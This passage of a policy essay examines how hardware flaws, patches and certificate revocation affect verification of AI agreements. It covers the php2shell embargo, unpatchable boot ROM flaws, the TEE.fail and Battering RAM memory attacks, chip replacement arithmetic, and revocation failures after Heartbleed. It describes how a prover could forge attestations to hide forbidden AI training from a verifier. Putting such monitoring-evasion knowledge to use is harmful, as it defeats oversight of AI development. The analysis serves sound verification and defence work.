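Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified shipping the fix before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that the reports do not hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to ship early. Amazon's finding of one attempt against a decoy gives Lorenc some support, but it is weak evidence of a wider campaign. Shipping early protected Chainguard's customers but put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers could also study the fix in Chainguard's packages.

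The maintainers kept to their timetable but reserved the right to release sooner if details got out or attacks began. The European Union's emergency response team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to get ready to patch at once. The EU team added that those who could not should consider disconnecting their applications from public networks.

The fixes came out on 21 October as planned. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity by attackers began shortly afterwards and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Some sites went into maintenance mode as a precaution.

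By the end of the month, Whittaker wrote that mass hacking had largely not happened. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, has since asked whether the security industry overreacted. That is hard to settle, because the emergency patching may be why so little happened.

The PHP and Android figures measure different things. PHP's maintainers released a prepared fix within about a day of the leak, but that figure doesn't include the time server owners took to install it. The Pixel figure covers the whole time until owners could install new firmware, for fixes that mostly attracted little attention. In an AI agreement, a flaw in the monitoring system would presumably get the urgent treatment PHP received in October. That treatment could come late, though. PHP's maintainers had known about one of the flaws for the previous two years and did not treat it as urgent until somebody showed that an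 attack would work.

### Why a patch helps attackers

The burst of attacks after the PHP release was predictable, because anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them. The differences show where the mistake was and often what kind of mistake it was, so an attacker can study a short passage instead of searching the whole program. This is easy with PHP because the source code is public. Compiled firmware is harder to compare, and encrypted microcode harder still, but a maker cannot count on either staying unreadable.

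Poireault points out that even the range of affected versions, which the forum post revealed, can help attackers identify a flaw before the patch is available.

The exposure window therefore becomes more dangerous after publication. Until then, only those who have found the flaw themselves, or heard about it in confidence, can use it. Afterwards, every unpatched machine is exposed to anyone able to read the patch. Intel's default setting leaves a year of the window in this more dangerous period. Publication would help less capable states more than a state that had already found the flaw.

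### The dilemma of enforcement

Once a fix exists, the verifier has to decide when to stop accepting unpatched machines. Refusing them immediately excludes honest parties who have not had time to install the fix, but waiting means cheaters can keep exploiting the flaw. During the wait, a cheating prover's unpatched machine looks no more suspicious than any other machine awaiting the update.

According to Intel's documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, the service applies new reference data immediately, but cloud providers need time to patch all their machines, so many legitimate machines show up as out of date after a recovery. Customers may therefore need to accept these machines "within well-defined limits" to keep their businesses running.

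The earlier invented example, in which new firmware appears on day 150 and the honest data centres finish installing it on day 210, shows the drawbacks that different limits would have.

| Verifier's rule | Rejects old firmware from | Honest data centres without accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject at once | Day 150 | Up to 60 days |
| Allow 60 days | Day 210 | None |
| Allow 90 days, as in the original example | Day 240 | None |
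| Allow a year, as with Intel's default | Day 515 | None |

The flaw dates from day 0, so the exposure window in days equals the day number of the rejection. Extending the allowance from 60 days to a year adds 305 days to the window and helps no honest data centre in the example. A year-long allowance may be a reasonable default for a bank that rents cloud servers and mainly fears an interruption, but it would be a poor choice for a treaty verifier.

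Real data centres, however, will not all finish on the same day. With the SGX flaws described earlier, half of the product lines still had no new BIOS after about 52 days. If a fix needs a new BIOS and the delay is similar, a 60-day limit would cut off many operators who had done nothing wrong. A fix that loads at run time justifies a much shorter limit, because the operator depends only on the chip maker and need not interrupt its work. The verifier could set the limit for each recovery once it knows which kind of fix is involved.

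The start date of the time limit also matters. One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months from the date of the machine's own TCB level. A TDX machine at the level of 12 August 2025 would have passed until 12 March 2026, 30 days after Intel disclosed recovery 21. If Intel had disclosed it in April, the same machine would have failed on the day of the disclosure. A limit counted from the disclosure of the new flaw would give every operator the same notice.

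A verifier can also set rules for individual flaws. Intel's reference data links old TCB levels to numbered security advisories, so a verifier can accept machines that lack a minor fix and reject those with a flaw that would let a prover forge evidence. This avoids rejecting honest evidence over minor flaws, but it requires a complete list of advisories. In recoveries 18 and 20, Intel's verification library could omit advisories that concerned the TDX module, although it still reported correctly whether a machine was out of date. Until Intel released a corrected library in late 2025, a verifier that checked only for particular advisories could have accepted machines that its rules excluded.

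## Flaws in boot ROM and silicon that no update can reach

AMD could make up for its faulty signature check with new microcode. A flaw in the boot ROM is harder to repair this way because the ROM runs before any code an update could supply. If the weakness lies in how the circuits work, there may be no faulty code to correct.

### Why makers fix the boot ROM in silicon

Making the boot ROM permanent prevents attackers from replacing it. If the maker could rewrite it, so could anyone who stole the maker's signing key or found a mistake in the update routine. They could install a version that accepts any firmware and reports it as genuine, and no earlier code would catch the change.

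MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, explains that the same permanence prevents the maker of a flawed root of trust from correcting its code or replacing stolen keys stored in it, so owners may have to take the devices out of service. The damage spreads further if devices share a secret. MITRE gives the example of Siemens' S7-1500 industrial controllers, which all hold the same cryptographic material. Someone who obtains it from one controller can produce altered firmware that the others accept.

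### Three flaws in phones and a games console

In April 2018, a flaw became public in the boot ROM of the Nintendo Switch's Nvidia Tegra X1 chip. Kate Temkin, who discovered it, called it a "coding mistake". According to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), she believed that it affected every Switch then in existence and that only a hardware revision could fix it.

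In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, which lets someone run their own code on Apple devices during startup. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, knew of no practical solution. They wrote that only replacing the device would guarantee immunity.

Apple's next two generations of phone chips were immune to checkm8 but had a different flaw, which the security firm Paradigm Shift published in June 2026 under the name usbliter8. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* reports that the firm coordinated the disclosure with Apple.

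| Flaw | Devices affected | Access needed | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1, 2018 | Every Switch sold until then, and other devices with older Tegra chips | Physical, through the USB port | Corrected new units at the factory; older ones stayed flawed |
| checkm8, 2019 | Apple chips A5 to A11: iPhone 4S to iPhone X, and some iPads, watches and Apple TVs | Physical, with the device plugged into a computer | No patch; later chips do not have the flaw |
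| usbliter8, 2026 | Apple chips A12, A13, S4 and S5: iPhone XS to iPhone 11, some watches, the HomePod mini | Physical, with a cheap hobbyist circuit board | No patch; chips from the A14 onward were already safe |

All three flaws involve a recovery mode, which lets a factory or repair shop load software over USB when the rest of a device's software is damaged. The boot ROM has to handle this outside input before any later protection is running. The designer of a monitoring chip could leave the mode out, but then a failed update might make the chip permanently unusable.

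Most phone owners can tolerate these flaws because exploiting them requires physical access, which makes theft and seizure the main risks, but a prover with its own data centres already has that access.

A phone can run current software and still have a flawed boot ROM. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) notes that the iPhone 11 runs the latest version of Apple's operating system and will get the next one. A verifier that checked only software versions could not distinguish it from a phone without the flaw. The public learned of the problem almost eight years after the oldest phone with the A12 chip went on sale in September 2018.

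Replacement hardware can also introduce a new flaw. Someone who replaced an iPhone X with an iPhone 11 because of checkm8 exchanged one permanent flaw for another, though nobody outside Apple could have told them so at the time.

### Attacks on server memory

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors. All three target the connection between the processor and its memory.

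| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, the current type |

These are design flaws, whereas the Tegra flaw was a programming error. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues at Birmingham, says the weakness is in the hardware architecture itself. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arose. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel adopted a simpler scheme that gave up some of the earlier guarantees.

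Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000, and some companies that relied on the protected modes argued that the expense and the need for a laboratory made it unrealistic. Chuang and colleagues carried one out with second-hand equipment. Although a government could have afforded either version, cheap, simple equipment means that ordinary technicians could do the work in many data centres at once, and that the verifier has no unusual purchases to watch for.

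The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest trust status, and could then sign anything with them. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected mode such as SGX or TDX.) TCB recovery cannot expose such a forgery, because the machine has every update.

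The attack also defeated Nvidia's attestation, although the researchers had found no flaw in the AI chip. Using the key from the ordinary processor beside it, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads without protection and still passed the check. Under an AI agreement, a prover could keep one compliant machine to produce valid attestations and use others for forbidden work.

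Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this type, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that microcode could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

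The makers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents servers from a cloud company wants protection from hackers and dishonest administrators, and it relies on the cloud company to keep intruders out of the building. The blockchain projects that Chuang and colleagues attacked had used the same processors to avoid having to trust whoever owned the machine. A treaty verifier would need to avoid that too.

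### Limits that later stages can impose

The cheapest response to a permanent flaw is to limit what an attacker gains from it. Apple's phones have a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, which guards passcodes and encryption keys. Hatleback and colleagues point out that someone who uses checkm8 on a stolen phone still can't read the data the Enclave protects without the owner's passcode or fingerprint, and a restart removes any software changes the attacker made.

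Both limits are weaker with usbliter8. TechSpot reports that altered firmware survives a restart. The flaw does not compromise the Secure Enclave directly, but Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot ROM opens further ways to attack it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*.

A restart is little help to a treaty verifier, since a prover who controls the machine can repeat the attack afterwards. It is more useful to keep the attestation key in a security processor that the flawed boot ROM cannot reach, because the verifier may then still be able to rely on some of that processor's attestations. The Tegra X1 had no such separation. Temkin's team found that the flaw compromised its whole root of trust and exposed secrets burned into its fuses, so if it had been used for monitoring, the verifier would also have had to revoke the chip's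 keys.

Later code can't do much about the memory attacks, because the prover gets the key without running forbidden software on the security processor or changing the firmware.

### Guarding the machines

If an attack needs physical access, the verifier can try to prevent that access. Large cloud companies already guard their data centres with armed staff, biometric locks and constant surveillance, which the essay from Ritual argues is a substantial defence. An outsider would have to get equipment into the building, fit it to a running server and leave, and several people would probably know about it.

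However, a treaty verifier cannot rely on the prover's own guards, and TEE.fail takes only about 15 minutes, according to the same essay, so even a short gap in the verifier's camera coverage could be enough for an attack. KU Leuven adds that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes. Once a key has been extracted, the verifier can still receive forgeries even after restoring its seals and cameras.

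*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question Elod posted on Intel's forum, points out that someone could steal a processor's key months or years before the processor is installed, for instance from a second-hand chip, and use it later. Sealing a data centre is therefore not enough if the prover has already had the processors in its own warehouse. The verifier would have to track them from the factory or give each machine a new identity after sealing it.

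Most changes since TEE.fail have been attempts to establish where a machine is and who controls it, which an ordinary attestation does not show. The essay's developer could start Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud. Chuang and colleagues report that operators of protected systems have begun to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Some are going further and accepting only individual processors they know to be in guarded places.

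Such a list would make cheating much slower under a treaty. Suppose a hall has 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, and each server has one key to steal. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine processor, the prover needs only one key, which takes 15 minutes to steal. If the verifier expects a separate report from each of the 12,500 servers on its list, a prover who wants to falsify a tenth of them needs 1,250 keys. One team working around the clock would take 13 days to steal them, and would have to do so without being caught on camera. A determined state could finish sooner by using more teams.

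Intel is working on a standard format for statements about ownership, an idea that predates TEE.fail. The July draft *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) lets someone sign a statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. The verifier matches the statement against an identifier in the processor's attestation. According to the draft, if the owner resets the machine to its factory state, it gets a new identifier and the old statements no longer apply.

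A verifier that distrusts the prover would have little reason to trust the prover's signature on such a statement. But the draft allows someone other than the owner to sign, so an inspectorate could watch the reset, seal the machine and sign the statement. The inspectorate would have to choose a short period of validity, because the format has no built-in way to withdraw a statement. Intel's software makes statements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise keeping the period short and suggest renewing statements at each TCB recovery.

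The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, has also drafted guidance on physical tampering in data centres. Its *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) covers the link between a processor and a separate security chip, but not the link to main memory that TEE.fail uses. None of these measures repairs the memory encryption, and Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on it to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

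### How long a corrected chip takes

The dates are clearest for the Switch. The hackers reportedly told Nintendo, Nvidia and Google about the flaw around three months before releasing it, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*, which puts the warning in about January 2018. On 10 July, about six months after the warning, a Switch hacker known as SciresM passed on reports that new consoles on sale resisted the attack, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Osborne, in *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units*, dates the flaw's exposure to late 2017, which would make the gap seven months or more.

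Nintendo was this quick because it did not have to wait for a new chip design. The Tegra X1 has a set of fuses that can hold small corrections to its boot code. The factory burns in the corrections and then blows another fuse so that nobody can add more, as HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail* explains. Leaving that last fuse intact would have let Nintendo correct consoles it had already sold, but it might also have let an attacker rewrite their boot code. A redesigned console, known as Mariko, was in preparation but was not yet on the market in July.

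Six months is therefore probably near the fast end, and it applies to a small correction on a chip whose designers had left room for one. A change to the circuits has to be designed, tested and manufactured again, and usually waits for the next product. Apple releases a new phone chip about once a year. It sold its first phones with the A13 in September 2019 and its first with the A14, which does not have the usbliter8 flaw, in October 2020.

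There is not yet a design for server processors that resist the memory attacks. Chuang and colleagues say that encrypting a server's full memory without the weakness needs further research. A verifier that discovered such a break could not tell honest states when sound processors would be on sale.

Corrected chips can come with other problems. The first corrected Switches reportedly shipped with old system software that had a different known flaw, so they were not secure until their owners updated them. A verifier would so have to check the firmware on a replacement chip as well as its model number. It would also need a reliable way to tell corrected chips from old ones, since a prover could put an old chip in a new box. The factory could give every corrected chip a certificate from a new series and send the verifier the list.

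### Barring old chips from sensitive work

While corrected chips are scarce, the parties might leave the old ones in place but keep them off the most important work. Nintendo did something similar when it banned consoles from its online service after finding pirated games on them. The ban took away a service that owners wanted, and Nintendo could impose it remotely. But it applied only to consoles on which Nintendo had detected piracy, and those could still play games offline.

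The same limitation is more serious for AI chips. A cloud service can protect customers' secrets from a flawed processor by refusing to work with it. This works because the processor's owner needs something from the service, whereas a state that trains a model on its own chips with its own data needs nothing from the verifier.

Any restriction on old chips would therefore have to be physical. For instance, the parties could agree to split flawed chips into small groups without the fast connections that large training runs need. The owner could still use them to answer customers' questions with models that fit on a few chips, and inspectors could look for forbidden cables. An honest state would lose less than if it switched the machines off, but inspections would have to continue for as long as the chips existed.

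### The arithmetic of replacement

It is tempting to let growth solve the problem. Data centres are adding chips so quickly that a flawed generation soon becomes a small part of the total. Suppose that every installed chip is flawed on the day of discovery, that corrected chips are available at once, and that nobody retires anything. If installed capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years

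*flawed share = 1 / g^t = g^−t*

If capacity triples each year, flawed chips make up a third of it after one year and a ninth after two. If capacity doubles each year, they make up a half and then a quarter.

The assumption that corrected chips are available at once is too kind. If the factory needs *r* years to correct the chip, it goes on producing flawed ones in the meantime. The flawed stock grows by a factor of *g^r* before it stops growing, and for any later date

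*flawed share = g^(r − t)*

Here is the calculation for a million flawed chips, an assumed threefold growth rate and a six-month delay like the Switch's. It counts later chips by computing power, so a chip three times as fast counts as three.

| Years after discovery | Installed chips | Flawed chips, corrected at once | Flawed chips, corrected after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million (100%) | 1.0 million (100%) |
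| 0.5 | 1.7 million | 1.0 million (58%) | 1.7 million (100%) |
| 1 | 3.0 million | 1.0 million (33%) | 1.7 million (58%) |
| 2 | 9.0 million | 1.0 million (11%) | 1.7 million (19%) |
| 3 | 27.0 million | 1.0 million (4%) | 1.7 million (6%) |

The flawed chips' share of the world's capacity falls quickly, but after three years a violator still has at least as many of them to work with as on the day of discovery. What it can train depends on that number rather than on the share, and if training methods improve in the meantime, the same chips can produce a more capable model. The share does matter for judging whether a cheater could overtake everyone else, because a state that could secretly use 6% of the world's capacity is less likely to take the lead than one that could use all of it. But if the agreement forbids training above a certain level because the resulting model would be dangerous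 in itself, a smaller share does not reduce that danger.

Delay also adds more flawed chips when the stock is growing faster. If the stock doubles each year, a six-month wait for corrected chips adds 41% to the flawed stock. If it triples each year, the wait adds 73%, and if it quadruples, the flawed stock doubles. Honest buyers could stop installing flawed chips as soon as they learn of the problem, but they would then have no new capacity until the factory was ready to make corrected ones.

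Reducing the number means taking chips out. Once corrected chips are in production, output that would have doubled installed capacity is exactly enough to replace it, so full replacement takes one doubling time:

*replacement time = ln 2 / ln g*

Replacing all the flawed chips would take about 7.6 months at threefold annual growth, or a year at twofold growth, if every new chip replaces an old one and nobody's capacity grows in the meantime. If only half of the output goes to replacement, the threefold case takes a year. Adding the six months spent on the correction gives 14 to 18 months from discovery to the removal of the last flawed chip. Replacement would probably take longer in practice, because data centres have to schedule the work and chip buyers would compete for the early supply.

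Nobody organised a replacement of the flawed Switch consoles, and nearly 20 million remained in use after the corrected ones appeared, by the count Osborne cites. Owners had no reason to give them up, and HotHardware advised readers who wanted to modify a Switch to buy a used one. Flawed AI chips could also become sought after because of their flaw. Honest companies would eventually retire them because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, which would leave second-hand dealers with plenty to sell to violators willing to accept the higher electricity bill.

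Inspectors would therefore have to see the old chips destroyed, or keep them under seal, and match each serial number against the factory's records. If a replacement programme accounted for 98% of the chips in the six-month example, about 35,000 would still be missing.

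## Revoking keys and certificates

Revocation should be the fastest recovery path, because it lets a verifier stop trusting a chip without locating it, and nobody has to install a patch or ship new hardware. But websites have relied on revocation for decades, using the same certificate format that Intel uses for its processors, and it has often been slow and has sometimes failed altogether.

### How a revocation reaches the verifier

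A website's certificate ties a public key to the site's name, and the visitor's browser acts as the verifier. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains the standard procedure:

1. The certificate authority that issued the certificate decides to revoke it. The owner may have reported a stolen key, or the authority may have found a mistake of its own.
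2. The authority adds the certificate's serial number and the time of revocation to a list, and signs the list. The certificate itself doesn't change, so a copy looks as good as before.
3. The browser downloads the list, checks its signature and date, and looks for the serial number.
4. The browser may keep using its copy until the date the authority has set for the next list. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, issued one list on 22 April 2026 with a next-update date of 1 May. A browser relying on that copy could have accepted a newly revoked certificate for nine days.

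A browser that cannot get revocation information either accepts the certificate anyway (a soft fail) or refuses it (a hard fail). Many programs accept it, so an attacker who can interrupt the connection can get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check. A treaty verifier would have to refuse, because otherwise a prover with a revoked key would gain from every interruption. But then an outage at the certificate authority would also make the verifier reject evidence from honest data centres. The verifier can reduce that risk by fetching the revocation list from several places, since the signature shows that a copy is genuine wherever it came from.

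### Lists, queries and short lifetimes

Downloading a long list to check one website takes too long for most visitors, so browser makers and certificate authorities have tried other methods.

| Method | How the verifier learns of a revocation | Possible delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Downloads the authority's list | Nine days in the example above | Long lists slow browsers down |
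| Online status check | Asks the authority about one certificate | Seven days in APNIC's example, because answers stay valid that long | The authority learns who visits which site, and an attacker can block the query |
| Stapled status | Receives a recent signed answer from the website itself | The same as for an online check | The website has to take part |
| Pushed list | Receives a condensed list from the browser maker | Days, depending on updates | The browser maker may leave certificates out |
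| Short-lived certificate | Sees that the certificate has expired | At most the certificate's lifetime | The authority has to issue new certificates constantly |

Online revocation checks put a heavy load on certificate authorities. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt was answering about 340 billion queries a month. Chrome stopped making these checks in 2012 and instead uses a list pushed to the browser, but APNIC found only 1,081 revoked certificates on it, fewer than the 1,562 on a single Let's Encrypt list. Wider coverage is feasible, since Mozilla compresses 6.7 gigabytes of certificate data into a 1.3-megabyte filter that it pushes to Firefox.

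Many of these difficulties come from serving billions of visitors who will not wait. An inspectorate checking a few hundred thousand machines could download the complete revocation list every hour. It could also require a stapled status with each attestation and fail any prover that could not show a recent one. Its main delays would come earlier, while somebody discovered the leak and the issuer decided to act.

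Google's Adam Langley has proposed using certificates that last only a few days, so that an authority can stop renewing a certificate instead of revoking it. If a key is equally likely to be stolen on any day of its certificate's life, the thief has half the lifetime left on average, which is 100 days for a 200-day certificate and three and a half days for a seven-day one. APNIC points out that if authorities refresh their revocation lists weekly, revoking a one-week certificate gains little over letting it expire.

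Certificate expiry doesn't protect against the unnoticed theft of a key if the authority keeps renewing the certificate for that key, which Langley's proposal allows. Changing the key at each renewal would force the thief to steal again, provided the new key isn't derived from a secret the thief already has.

### Heartbleed in 2014

Thousands of website owners had reason to revoke their certificates on 7 April 2014, when the Heartbleed flaw became public after two years in OpenSSL. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include the private key, and OpenSSL kept no log that owners could check for such reads. Each affected site had to install the patch, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

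In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues studied 628,692 valid certificates from 166,124 of the million most popular domains, using roughly weekly scans of the internet from October 2013 to April 2014. They used a combination of features typical of the affected OpenSSL versions to identify servers that had once been vulnerable. This method identified 98.1% of the 8,651 servers that another team had found vulnerable on 9 April.

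They counted 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. About three weeks after the announcement, the owners' progress on each task was very uneven:

| Task | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Patch the server | About 90% |
| Replace the certificate | 26.7% |
| Revoke the old certificate | Under 13% |

After the patch, a thief who had copied a site's key could still use it with the old certificate, which is public, to impersonate the site to visitors whose traffic the thief could intercept. Replacing the certificate did not prevent this, because the old one stayed valid unless it was revoked. Yet owners did not revoke the old certificate in 60% of the replacements they made in response to Heartbleed, and 4.1% of the new certificates used the old key, so those replacements gave no protection against a thief who had copied it.

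Zhang and colleagues found that 95% of revocation lists were less than a day old, while the number of revocations fell every weekend. They concluded that people, rather than the lists, were causing the delay, either by not reporting their keys or by not processing the reports. A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked had at least two years left before they expired.

These figures are now out of date. Website certificates no longer last for years, and many owners have software that replaces them automatically. But revocation was still unreliable in 2020. In *Trust Issue(r)s*, Cerenius, Kaller and colleagues analysed data from that year and observed websites still using 7% of revoked certificates after revocation. They estimated that the true share was at least 24%. The observed rate was highest for certificates revoked because of a compromised key, although the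 researchers could establish dates and reasons for only about a tenth of the revocations.

### The web's deadlines in practice

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, sets deadlines for revoking certificates according to the fault. An authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate if the private key has leaked or if the authority can no longer rely on its check that the applicant controls the website. It has five days for most other faults, such as wrong information in the certificate or a breach of the authority's own policy.

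DigiCert (2024), Microsoft PKI Services and the Chinese certificate authority SHECA (2025) each explained on Mozilla's public bug tracker why they had missed a revocation deadline. In April 2026, SSL.com faced a much larger revocation than DigiCert's and finished it within a day.

| Authority | Certificates to revoke | Deadline | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert, July 2024 | 83,267 | 24 hours | About 5 days |
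| Microsoft, April 2025 | About 75 million | 5 days | More than 6 months planned |
| SHECA, October 2025 | 6,920 | 5 days at first, 24 hours according to its closing report | About 8.5 days |
| SSL.com, April 2026 | 1.7 million | 24 hours | Within 24 hours |

DigiCert had left an underscore out of a code that customers used to prove control of their websites. On 29 July it warned them that it would revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. The next day a customer, Alegeus Technologies, went to court, and about three and a half hours before the deadline the court temporarily forbade the revocation. DigiCert then postponed all the revocations, not only those for Alegeus, partly because of the court order and partly because operators of critical infrastructure had told it they could not replace their certificates in time.

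DigiCert tried to separate customers with exceptional circumstances from the rest, but reviewing their claims took so long that it gave up. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for a phishing attempt. DigiCert's main explanation was that most of the customers still replaced certificates by hand. The team that manages Chrome's list of trusted authorities agreed that the customers were in real difficulty, but said it had no power to grant an exception.

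Because of a copying error, a Microsoft policy document stated that the company's certificates lacked a setting they had always had, so every certificate issued under the document breached the policy. Microsoft could revoke them in bulk, but its revocation lists would have grown to more than 600 megabytes, too large for some software to process. It therefore planned to revoke them in weekly batches from 28 May to 15 November 2025. By late August it had revoked 7.6 million certificates, and 36.9 million had expired before their scheduled revocation.

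SHECA depended on a partner, China Mobile Cloud, to replace many of its customers' certificates. The partner still had to write the software for this, and then could not install it because of a freeze on network changes during a large public event. Other customers replaced theirs by hand, and public holidays slowed everyone down. A critic on the bug tracker replied that the freeze allowed essential changes and repairs, and that replacing a revoked certificate was both.

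SSL.com revoked certificates because a supplier's component had not checked control of websites in the required way. Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, a post to Mozilla's security policy forum, called the revocation a success for planning. The case was also easier than DigiCert's. According to SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026), the problem affected only certificates issued through an automated system, so their owners could replace them immediately.

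SSL.com said its incident was not a security problem, and Microsoft's was a typing error. One commenter compared Microsoft's position to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. The argument for strict deadlines is that a certificate authority should not decide that its own mistakes are harmless. A treaty could reserve its shortest deadline for faults that let somebody forge evidence, but somebody other than the party at fault would have to decide which faults qualify.

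### Plans, drills and shorter lifetimes

In July 2025, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) made it compulsory for each certificate authority to have a mass-revocation plan that sets out what triggers it, who does what and how customers will be told. Each authority must test its plan every year and, since 1 December 2025, must also declare publicly that it has one. Twenty-nine authorities voted for the ballot and one abstained. Mozilla already required such plans.

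SHECA voted for the ballot and published its own plan that August, two months before it missed its deadline. It had told its partners what software they would need but had not checked that they had built it. In later drills with them, it found that some had no emergency staff outside working hours and that a certificate revocation could fail in their software without anybody being alerted.

Drills can easily miss such problems. In exercises by the German authority D-Trust (2026), employees played the outside participants, so the exercises tested the authority's own procedures but not whether its customers could respond. Let's Encrypt (2026) ran its annual drill on a test system with an invented rule violation, and planned to use the signal that prompts customers' software to renew at once. This is closer to a real event, although no working website would lose its certificate.

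A certificate authority that issues replacements before it has found every fault may have to revoke those too. In July 2026, the Greek authority HARICA had to revoke server certificates it had supplied to research institutions since 27 March. According to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), these included certificates that administrators had already renewed because of an earlier incident.

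The forum has also shortened the maximum lifetime of website certificates, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will cut it to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen key. They also keep revocation lists short, because authorities can drop certificates from the lists once they expire. Microsoft had issued about 100 million of the affected certificates over nine months, and 75 million were still valid when it learned of the error. With 47-day lifetimes, roughly 16 million would still have been valid, not counting the extra renewals that shorter lifetimes would have required.

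APNIC doubts that limiting certificates to 47 days will do much for security, since attackers now need minutes or hours rather than months. That criticism is fair if the limit is meant to protect against a stolen key. The larger benefit may be that the limit encourages automation, because few owners will want to renew by hand every six weeks. Owners who automate renewal for convenience can also replace a certificate in an emergency.

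### Which key leaked

Certificates for chips last much longer. Intel (2020) specifies that the certificate for a server's attestation hardware lasts about seven years, so a thief who steals the key on a random day has on average three and a half years before the certificate expires. Two intermediate authorities at Intel sign these certificates, one for machines with a single processor and one for machines with several. The authorities' own certificates last about 15 years, and the root certificate above them is valid until the end of 2049.

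How many honest machines a revocation disables depends on where the stolen key sits in this hierarchy.

| Stolen key | What has to become invalid | Machines that lose accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One machine's key | That machine's certificate | One |
| A key shared by a whole model | Every certificate that depends on it | Every machine of that model |
| An intermediate authority's key | The intermediate certificate | Every machine certified under it |
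| The maker's root key | The root certificate in every verifier's own software | Every machine from that maker |

If only an intermediate authority's key has leaked, the machines' own keys are still safe, and the maker can certify them again under a new intermediate, provided it has one ready. Microsoft considered revoking its intermediate authorities in 2025, which would have avoided enormous revocation lists, but it had no suitable standby to move its customers to. In the DigiNotar case, the browser makers had no less disruptive option than to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether.

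Shared keys inside chips are harder to deal with because new certificates do not replace them. In March 2026, a researcher reported extracting a "Global Wrapping Key" from one of Intel's Gemini Lake processors. A wrapping key encrypts other keys, and the name suggests that many chips share this one. Intel (2026) replied that the work appeared to extend earlier research, and to have used an outdated and improperly configured machine to exploit flaws that Intel had already addressed.

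Revoking a single machine's key does the least harm to honest owners, but the verifier has to know which key to revoke. In the earlier example of a hall with 12,500 servers, suppose a whistleblower reports that the operator has extracted 50 keys but doesn't know which ones. The verifier can either reject all 12,500 machines, 12,450 of which are sound, or keep accepting all of them, including the 50 with extracted keys.

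Checking signatures does not expose reports forged with a stolen key, because their signatures are valid. A verifier might notice contradictory reports signed with the same key, or reports signed with it in two places at once. This would catch a prover who uses a stolen key on a second machine while the first is still reporting, but not one who uses a server's key only to lie about that server. To detect those lies, inspectors would have to compare the reports with evidence that does not depend on the key, such as the server's power use.

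### What a maker can do after an extraction

TEE.fail released a bot that forged attestations with a genuine Intel key, so anyone could identify the key. Intel revoked it and told verifiers in a forum notice to fetch a revocation list dated after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the company publicly announced the attack. The sample checking tool supplied with the bot still accepted the forgeries because it contained an old copy of the list.

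A prover cheating on a treaty would not publish a bot that revealed its misuse of a key. Intel invites anyone who suspects that a key has been misused to report it, but a verifier would first need a reason to suspect misuse.

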